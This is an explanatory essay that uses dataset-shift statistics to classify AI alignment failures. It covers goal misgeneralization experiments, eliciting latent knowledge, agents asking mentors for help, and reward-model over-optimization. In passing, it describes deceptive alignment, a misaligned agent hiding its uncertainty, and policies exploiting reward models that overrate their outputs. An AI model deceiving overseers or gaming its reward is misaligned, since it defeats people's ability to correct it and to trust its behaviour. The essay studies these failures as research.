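# Covariate, label and concept shift as descriptions of alignment failure

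## Dataset shift and what it means for a system's values

Dataset shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the data a machine learning system learns from and the data it is used on. Researchers distinguish three main kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change. In label shift, some answers become more or less common. In concept shift, the right answer to a given input changes. Statisticians and computer scientists developed these terms for tasks such as spam filtering and medical diagnosis, where a standard outside the system determines which answer is right.

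AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, faces a related problem. Developers train a system on one set of situations and then release it into others, where it may behave in ways nobody wanted. How well the three kinds of shift describe such failures depends on what counts as the input and what counts as the right answer.

### The joint distribution and its two factorizations

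Let x stand for an input and y for the right answer to it. In spam filtering x is an email and y is "spam" or "legitimate". The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of each pairing of input and answer, and the rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first split, p(x) is how often each email arrives, and p(y|x) is the chance that an email with that content is spam. In the second, p(y) is the overall share of spam, and p(x|y) describes what spam and legitimate mail each look like. Both splits are always valid, but the choice between them matters when the world changes, because a change may affect one factor but not the other.

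In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) base the choice of how to factor p(x, y) on causation. In credit card fraud, the input (the user's behavior) determines whether the answer is "fraud", so p(x)p(y|x) is the natural split. In medical diagnosis, the answer (the disease) causes the input (the symptoms), so p(y)p(x|y) fits better.

With p for the training distribution and p′ for the distribution in deployment, the definitions are:

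- Covariate shift: p′(x) differs from p(x), while p′(y|x) = p(y|x).
- Label shift: p′(y) differs from p(y), while p′(x|y) = p(x|y).
- Concept shift: p′(y|x) differs from p(y|x).

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). One of the intended uses was sample surveys, where the people who respond often differ from the population being studied. The broader term dataset shift dates from 2009, when Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues brought together work on every case where the joint distribution differs between training and use in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Amos Storkey's opening chapter defined covariate shift and prior probability shift, an older name for label shift, and gave each a causal model. Concept shift came from a separate literature, which called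 it concept drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues renamed it to match the other terms as they tried to make the vocabulary more consistent. One earlier paper, for example, had defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which the usual definition holds constant.

Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit. Someone who keeps the same habits still has the same risk, so p(y|x) does not change.

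For label shift, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, imagine a reader of handwritten digits that learned from the numerals 0 to 9 and now receives only binary numbers. The digits 2 to 9 vanish, but a handwritten 0 or 1 looks the same as it did. (By Bayes' rule, a change in p(y) generally alters p(y|x) as well.)

Concept shift is familiar from ordinary language. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the examples of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which doctors have revised over time. Facts can also change. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, note that a language model trained before 2023 may still favor Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when a user asks which team Messi plays for.

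### Where the definitions disagree

Authors differ on whether concept shift requires p(x) to stay fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require it for problems in which the input determines the answer, as do Kouw and Loog (2018) in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*. If p(x) and p(y|x) both change, Moreno-Torres and colleagues class the case among "other" shifts, which they considered rarer than the rest and, as of 2012, impossible to solve.

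*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) counts such joint changes as concept shift and sees no reason to think they are rare, because a simple transformation that moves all the data in one direction can produce one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term broadly, counting any change in p(y|x) as concept shift whether or not the inputs change too.

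The broad definition suits the conduct of AI systems better. When a company moves an assistant from one country to another, the requests and the rules about them tend to change together, and the narrow definition has no name for this ordinary case. Concept shift here therefore means any change in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) also changes. Most cases of label shift now count as concept shift too, but the separate term is still useful for cases in which p(x|y) stays the same, because these have their own remedy.

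Covariate shift and label shift can also coincide. González and colleagues construct a case with two classes whose measurements never overlap. If one class becomes more common, the mix of inputs changes, but each input still belongs to the same class with certainty, so the case meets both definitions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a theoretical paper on estimating how common each class is, shows that under its assumptions nobody can tell covariate shift from label shift from the data alone. Assigning a failure to one of these categories therefore means claiming that something stayed the same, and that claim has to rest on knowledge of how the data came about.

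### Labels, intended target and behavior

To apply the terms to conduct, let x be the situation a system faces and y the behavior that the relevant people intend in it. For a language model, the situation includes the user's message, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and any documents the system has opened. Then p(x) is how often each situation arises, and p(y|x) is what people want done in it. The second is a probability because a recorded situation rarely determines the intended behavior completely. Two requests that look alike on the record may deserve different responses, and people may disagree about how to respond to either one.

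Statistical texts mostly use y for both the label in the dataset and the truth it represents. In a prognosis task that Kouw and Loog describe, the classes are "remission" and "complications", and people later count more outcomes as complications and label them accordingly. The definition and the labels change together, so treating them as one does no harm. Conduct requires more care because three things can differ from one another.

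The training labels are the recorded judgments (demonstrations, ratings, or reward function scores). The intended target is the behavior that the relevant people want, and the model's behavior is what the system does. If a contractor misreads its instructions and rates a thousand conversations by the wrong standard, the labels change but the target does not. If a new law makes last year's helpful answer unacceptable, the target changes while the old labels stay the same. If a developer ships an update that makes the model more talkative, only the behavior has changed, so there is no dataset shift.

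An alignment failure is a gap between a system's behavior and the target behavior. Training reduces the gap between behavior and labels, so it helps with alignment only as far as the labels match the target, and only in situations that resemble the labeled ones.

Classifying a shift also requires deciding who sets the target. It could be the user who makes the request, the developer who writes the specification, or society through its laws and customs. They often agree, but when they do not, the classification depends on which one is chosen. Suppose that public opinion turns against a practice that a developer still endorses. The system has suffered concept shift if society sets the target, but not if the developer does. In one survey, Yang and colleagues call a model reliable if it performs its intended functions under difficult conditions, including distribution shift, and responsible if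 its behavior agrees with ethical principles and societal values. A system could keep doing what its developer intended through every change of setting and still not be responsible by this definition.

### A worked example: the office calendar

An office AI assistant might, for example, have to decide whether to share a colleague's calendar with someone who asks for it. To keep the arithmetic short, we describe each request by one feature, whether it comes from inside or outside the company.

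In training, 90% of requests are internal and 10% external. The people in charge intend the assistant to share in 95% of internal cases and 20% of external ones. The trained model shares in 95% of internal cases, as intended, but in 60% of external ones. Write t(x) for the intended rate of sharing in situation x and m(x) for the model's rate. The average gap is the difference between them, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

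average gap = Σ p(x) |m(x) − t(x)|

For the training mix this comes to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. The figure looks small because the one serious error, 40 percentage points on external requests, affects only a tenth of the traffic.

Now suppose the company takes on many outside partners and external requests rise to half of the total. This is covariate shift, because the mix of requests has changed but people's wishes have not. The model hasn't changed either, yet the gap becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, five times as large as before.

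Suppose instead that the mix of requests stays at 90 to 10, but the company adopts a privacy rule that lowers the intended rate of sharing inside the company from 95% to 30%. The model still shares in 95% of those cases, so the gap is now 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.625. This is concept shift, and most of the gap comes from requests that the model used to handle correctly.

| Setting | Requests (internal / external) | Intended sharing | Model's sharing | Average gap |
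|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% / 10% | 95% / 20% | 95% / 60% | 0.04 |
| More outside partners (covariate shift) | 50% / 50% | 95% / 20% | 95% / 60% | 0.20 |
| New privacy rule (concept shift) | 90% / 10% | 30% / 20% | 95% / 60% | 0.625 |

The average gap compares rates, so it gives only a lower bound on the share of wrong decisions. A model that refuses 5% of internal requests, the intended rate, may still be refusing the wrong ones.

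These numbers also don't show why the model approves 60% of external requests. Perhaps the annotators who labeled the training data were careless and approved 60% of them, in which case the model learned its labels accurately but the labels were wrong. Or the annotators may have approved 20%, and the model, with few external examples to learn from, generalized too much from internal ones. Either way, the model already made this error on external requests before covariate shift made those requests more common.

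### The standard remedies

Kouw and Loog derive the usual corrections from one identity. A system's average loss in deployment (the average cost of its errors) equals its average loss over the training distribution if each example carries the weight

w(x,y) = p′(x,y) / p(x,y)

Each training example is weighted by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training, so an example that is twice as common in deployment counts twice. Computing this ratio directly would require labeled data from both settings, and the deployment setting usually has none. If we assume that part of the distribution is the same in both settings, that part cancels out of the ratio.

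Under covariate shift p(y|x) cancels, so the remedy is to reweight each training example by p′(x)/p(x), which requires no new labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a common method: train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then convert its output into weights. In the calendar case, if external requests rise from 10% to 50% of inputs, each external example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each internal one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the labels were right but the model had fit external requests poorly, the new weights put more emphasis on fitting them. If the annotators had wrongly approved 60%, the same weights reinforce the mistake.

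Under label shift, p(x|y) is the same in the training data and the new data, so it cancels from the ratio of their joint distributions. Engineers can then correct for the shift by weighting each training example by p′(y)/p(y), which they can estimate from the classifier's known error pattern and its average predictions on the new data.

Under concept shift the term p′(y|x)/p(y|x) remains, and the remedy is to collect new labels and train on them. Unlabeled inputs are not enough, because estimating p′(y|x) requires new situations paired with their right answers. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme example of everyone agreeing overnight to call cats dogs and dogs cats. The photographs would look exactly as before, so no analysis of them could uncover the switch. The same is true of the calendar assistant's requests after the privacy rule. They arrive in the same proportions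 and wording as before, and unless the rule itself appears in the input, nothing in them reveals that 95% has become 30%. When a target drifts slowly, developers can update the existing model with a little fresh data instead of starting over, but that data still needs labels.

Reweighting for covariate shift has limits too. Shimodaira showed that the density ratio is the best weight, given enough data, when the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relation between input and answer. For instance, a straight line fitted to a curve predicts better if training gives more weight to the part of the curve where the line will be used. For a correctly specified model, unweighted training is best given enough data. Storkey goes further and concludes that covariate shift has no bearing on what a true conditional model should predict for a given input, and that the gain from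 reweighting is computational, because it allows a simple model to replace a richer one over a small region. On this argument, a new mix of familiar situations should do little harm to a flexible model trained on plentiful and correct data.

Reweighting can't correct for unfamiliar situations, because it works only within the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce with non-zero probability. If the calendar assistant had trained only on internal requests, the weight for external ones would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there would be no external examples to apply it to. The textbook chapter describes a startup that had a similar problem with a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly,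 but by age, hormone levels and diet as much as by disease, and conventional corrections were unlikely to fix the problem.

### The failures to classify

Five kinds of alignment failure might be described in these terms. In goal misgeneralization, a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations, though that goal matched the intended one only in training. In over-optimization, developers train a system against a reward model, a network that learned from human judgments to score outputs, until the score keeps rising while the quality people want falls. A system with outdated norms still behaves in ways that people wanted when they labeled its data but have since come to reject. In undefined cases, a system meets a situation for which nobody has yet decided what it should do, so p(y|x) has no value there. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well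 under supervision because it expects good behavior to serve a different goal of its own.

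## The view that the target is fixed and only the situations are new

Many researchers trace alignment failures to unfamiliar inputs or, in statistical terms, to covariate shift. On this view, people know what they want from a system and still want the same thing after release. The system fails because it meets situations in which its training did not determine what it should do.

In the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that developers presumably saw no serious misbehavior in training, or they would not have released the system. If it misbehaves later, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment. Plaut's examples include neural networks that detected pneumonia less well on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing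 away from a crosswalk. The definition of pneumonia and the need to stop for pedestrians had not changed.

Plaut also counts jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a language model's refusals, as distribution shift that an adversary causes on purpose. Even deceptive alignment fits, because he judges alignment by behavior. If a system behaves well only under supervision, the end of supervision is the shift that brings out the bad behavior. He allows some exceptions. Some failures already occur in training, where developers either miss them because they are rare or decide to accept them. Several agents that each behave safely alone can also cause harm when they interact.

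### From distribution shift to goal misgeneralization

By 2016, AI safety researchers counted distribution shift among their field's practical problems. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors and then damages an office with them. The office's owners would have objected from the start, but the factory data contained nothing about offices. The researchers wanted a system to perform well on new inputs or, failing that, to recognize that it was performing badly.

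Their account covered every kind of bad performance, including both a robot that freezes in an office and one that scrubs the office efficiently with the wrong chemicals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) separated these two cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. In a capability generalization failure, the agent stops acting sensibly in the new setting. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Other writers had drawn this distinction by 2019, but Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations. They argue that the competent failure may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

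In their definition, developers train an agent to maximize a reward R, the intended objective, and then deploy it in an environment that differs in some respect from the training environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′, the behavioral objective.

To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ, the record of what it did. One explanation treats the agent as pursuing some goal, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule with no goal:

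p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this on a small grid where they could compute both sums. An agent that walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as an agent that found the goal in its new place. An agent that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.0674. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments, so in their other experiments they inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

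The same year, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to every kind of learning system. It describes two functions that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one the model learns depends on chance and on its inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. The paper also requires that the model be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting, so that a lack of skill does not count as a wrong goal.

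In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the correct order. In training, a partner bot that knows the order often leads the way, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy, although its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure.

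The developers never rewarded the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which the feedback is faulty. In the spheres example, the feedback was correct but underspecified, because "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" earned the same reward in training.

### CoinRun and keys-and-chests

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

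By the end of training, according to Plaut, such an agent collects the coin roughly 95% of the time. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested their standard agent on 50,000 new levels in which the coin had been moved, and it collected the coin 59.13% of the time. That is only slightly more often than a policy that does nothing but move or jump to the right, which collected the coin in 55.50% of levels because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that the difference of 3.63 percentage points comes from avoiding monsters and lava. They also observed the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

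"Move right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behavior. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, which estimates future reward, had a different proxy. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin did not significantly change its estimates.

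In keys-and-chests, the agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and opening chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show how many keys it holds. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it comes across them more often than it earns reward.

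Both cases are covariate shift. Let x be everything on the screen and y the move that best serves the designers' goal. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin wherever it lay, so the right move for any screen is the same before and after the change. Screens with the coin in the middle of a level had zero probability in training and became common after the change. In the maze game, an arrangement of walls, keys and chests calls for the same move in both sets of mazes, and the experimenters changed only how often each arrangement occurs.

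This classification depends on the designers having an intention that covers the new screens. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines rather than gems. If nobody had decided whether color or shape mattered, p(y|x) would be undefined for this choice, so the agent could not get it wrong.

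The classification also depends on how much x includes. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user named Alice and her friends. Once the pandemic begins, it keeps pushing for restaurants when Alice asks for a video call. If x includes the pandemic, this is covariate shift, because the goal "arrange meetings the way Alice prefers" stays the same. If x is only the text of her first request, it is concept shift, because the same words now call for a different answer.

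Shah and colleagues point out that they and others designed many of these examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. The theory also doesn't predict which goal a given training run will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing an agent's training pipeline is enough to predict its behavior in unfamiliar environments. It covers agents from more than 100 pipelines, each tested in more than 250 such environments.

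### Why reweighting does not settle the goal

If these failures are covariate shift, the standard remedy should apply, which is to weight each training example by p′(x)/p(x) (importance weighting).

Suppose that in 0.1% of training levels the coin lies away from the right-hand wall, so that getting the coin and running right require different moves, and that 90% of deployment levels are like this. Each of these levels then gets a weight of 0.9/0.001 = 900, while the others get 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1. In a training set of 10,000 levels, 10 levels carry 90% of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², a common measure of how much information a weighted sample contains, is about 12. The reweighted training set favors the right goal, but it is only about as reliable as 12 equally weighted levels, and an agent could do well on the 10 heavily weighted ones by memorizing them.

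If no training level separates the two goals, as in the original CoinRun experiment, reweighting has no effect at all. Call the policy that seeks the coin f₁ and the policy that runs right f₂. The weighted training loss is

Σ w(x) L(f(x), y)

where L is the cost of an error. If f₁ and f₂ make the same moves on every training input, each term of the sum is the same for both, whatever the weights. The levels that could tell them apart lie outside the support of the training distribution. More training levels of the old kind would not help either, since the two policies agree on those as well.

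Without shared support, developers need new situations labeled with the right answers, as they would if the target had moved. But the old labels remain correct, so developers can add the new examples to the old ones. In CoinRun, the failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels.

### How many distinguishing situations training needs

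Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this kind of covariate shift in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than a constant C below the best possible on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

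Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed set of levels. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so they assume it stops at a policy whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, one of the policies training could stop at is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

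For example, suppose α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere goes wrong in only 0.1% of training levels, so it loses at most 0.001 in training, which is well within the tolerance. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues make no assumption about which goals a network tends to learn.

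Their alternative is to train the agent against an adversary that chooses the levels. A policy's regret on a level is the gap between its score and the best score possible there. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of its way, so the adversary supplies more of those levels until the agent goes for the coin. The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of the best possible score in deployment, for any α and β. Unlike importance weighting, this method doesn't need an estimate of p′(x), because the adversary searches for the levels where the agent does badly.

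Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid worlds. In two of them, a mouse looks for cheese. In non-distinguishing levels, the cheese is in the top left corner in one world and on a dish in the other. The third world is a version of keys-and-chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in non-distinguishing levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and evaluated every agent on distinguishing levels.

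| Grid world | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training generalized correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |

So no single percentage is safe for every task, and the 2% that worked in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these three worlds. The adversarial methods usually needed a much smaller share. With cheese in the corner, all of them generalized correctly at 1%. The most flexible adversary, which could also edit existing levels, was highly robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. But it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score on each level, which is seldom available outside small test environments.

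With a more realistic estimate of regret, based on the highest score the agent had ever achieved on a level, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in keys-and-chests. Agents rarely get high scores by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret could stay low even when an agent did badly there.

When α was exactly zero, the adversary could prevent the failure only when its edits could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. The method also requires a reward that remains correct in the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

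### When nobody can label the new situations

A designer can put a coin anywhere and still know that the agent should fetch it. But for some tasks, people cannot supply the right answer in the situations that matter most, even though one exists.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples that a human engineer has labeled, all of them correctly. The system may learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would conclude, since both goals fit the labels perfectly. The two goals give different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. What counts as correct code has not changed, so this is covariate shift from code that the engineer can check to code that the engineer cannot.

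Friedl and colleagues call a fact latent if the people asking about it cannot observe it directly. They want a system that answers honestly about latent facts, which means reporting its own best guess. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is optimal for both in every training situation. They prove that a training method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations if the method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, and if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that differs greatly from it outside training.

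Applied to honesty, this means that an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training, but would make them elsewhere, may still end up with a system that imitates the evaluator's judgment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the system can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator, because honest answers would sometimes earn less reward. In that second case the labels are wrong, so it is not goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense.

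The first result assumes that the training method does not favor any one of the agents that behave equally well in training. In practice, networks learn some patterns more easily than others, and this bias could favor honesty or imitation. Developers might also select agents by examining their internal computations. The theorem therefore does not establish how often the wrong goal would emerge, but it shows that correct feedback on behavior cannot rule it out.

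This case is harder than CoinRun for the view that the target is fixed. The target exists and doesn't change, but the usual fix for missing support, training on the new situations, isn't available because nobody can write the labels.

### The coffee robot and the vase

Plaut illustrates this kind of ambiguity with a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients. In deployment, the surface also holds a vase. The training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The robot's owner could easily say which it is, but the robot cannot work it out from what it has learned.

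Adding vases to the training data would solve the problem for vases, but Plaut doubts that developers could cover every object and event in advance, especially since new situations keep arising after training. He also does not expect any training method to make a system always generalize correctly, because the information needed to settle such cases is missing. Constant human supervision would supply that information, but it becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and people may be too slow to check each action before the system takes it. An AI supervisor may misgeneralize too.

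He concludes that the agent should recognize when it is uncertain or in unfamiliar circumstances, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives, for instance by doing nothing. In statistical terms, the agent asks for a label for an input that training did not cover. Shah and colleagues had made a similar proposal, in which a system keeps track of all the functions that fit its training data and defers to people when those functions disagree. They warn that such a system may be too conservative if it acts only when all the functions agree.

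Armstrong and colleagues tried a version of this in CoinRun and found that a single human answer can help considerably. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward, and then constructed two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training, corresponding to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand side. A person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the correct one. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a variant that received no human answer and pursued the average of both hypotheses, and 59.13% for the standard agent. The algorithm is proprietary to a company, Aligned AI, and the paper tests it only on CoinRun.

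### Experiments on asking for help

Armstrong and colleagues decided in advance when the human would be consulted, but Plaut's proposal requires the agent itself to notice that something is new. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing methods can do this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always on the right and another on levels with the coin in random places. The second agent served as the mentor, a stand-in for a human supervisor. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

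In their initial methods, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain about its next move, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability compared with training. All five versions did better than an agent that never asked. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level.

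Trinh and colleagues then turned to anomaly detection, using Deep SVDD, a method that learns what normal inputs look like and gives unusual ones a high score. They applied it to both the screen image and the agent's internal representation of it, and it did better than the measures of uncertainty. They also tried an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability. Random asking clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and roughly matched those based on anomaly detection. This is probably because random requests are spread throughout the level, so some come early enough for the mentor to steer the agent to the coin.

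They trained two systems on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor, to see how much better an agent could do. This would not be possible in practice, but it shows what information is available. Both systems far outperformed every other method. The one that received the screen as input called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the first agent's internal representation called the mentor 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to call the mentor near ledges, where the coin often was.

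Trinh and colleagues infer that the first agent's internal representation does not include the coin. In training, the coin's position added no information beyond what the right-hand wall provided, so the agent had no need to track the coin. This is a serious difficulty for Plaut's proposal, because the training that leads an agent to the wrong goal may also remove the information it would need to notice the problem.

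In a 2026 follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, which Plaut summarizes, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble, another of the more sophisticated detection methods, beat an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, and in the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut suggests that established detectors fail here because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than the ones their designers usually study.

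He also cautions that asking at every step with a fixed probability works only because the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun. An agent that has spent a long time in a level without finding the coin will probably ask eventually, and going to the wall first does it no harm. If reaching the wall killed the agent, asking afterward would be useless.

A further objection is that a misaligned agent might have reason not to ask, or to hide its uncertainty. Plaut agrees, so he proposes asking as part of the training that makes a system aligned, not as a way to catch one that already has other goals. If the agent is uncertain about its own objective, asking helps it achieve that objective.

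He and his colleagues have also proved that asking for help can work in principle, even when some mistakes are irreparable. Their algorithm performs nearly as well as the mentor over time, while the rate at which it asks for help falls toward zero. The proof assumes that what an agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut calls the second assumption unrealistic. In CoinRun, an agent using its own internal representation would have rated a level with the coin in the middle as very similar to the levels it had trained on.

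## When training itself moves the inputs: over-optimized reward models

In CoinRun, the inputs changed because experimenters moved the coin. Training itself can also change the inputs. Developers commonly train language models to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgments. As the language model changes, its responses resemble the ones people judged less and less, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

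### From human judgments to a trained policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts and good responses. The resulting first policy, π₁, then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better response in each pair.

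Next, developers fit the reward model r to these choices. They generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by 2 points wins about 88% of the time. Fitting means adjusting the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

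Then reinforcement learning begins. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it with no human judgment involved, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers also subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₁.

For the reward model, the input x is a prompt and a response, and y is the judgment that people would give. People's standards stay the same while the policy trains, so p(y|x) does not change, but every update to the policy changes p(x). This is covariate shift caused by the optimizer. For the policy, x is only the prompt, and the prompts can stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model's shift the same way. Typical results are repetitive,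 wordy or stylistically exaggerated responses that score well but that people judge poorly.

In Storkey's example, the smoking ban changed people's habits without regard to where the cancer model made its errors. An optimizer, by contrast, moves the inputs toward high scores, and a response can score high either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### The rise and fall of the true score

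Researchers had often seen over-optimization but had not measured it carefully, because human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized against the smaller models, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest reward model score is kept.

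The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' own scores kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the first policy, two formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early improvement and β reflects how fast it wears off. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful further into optimization.

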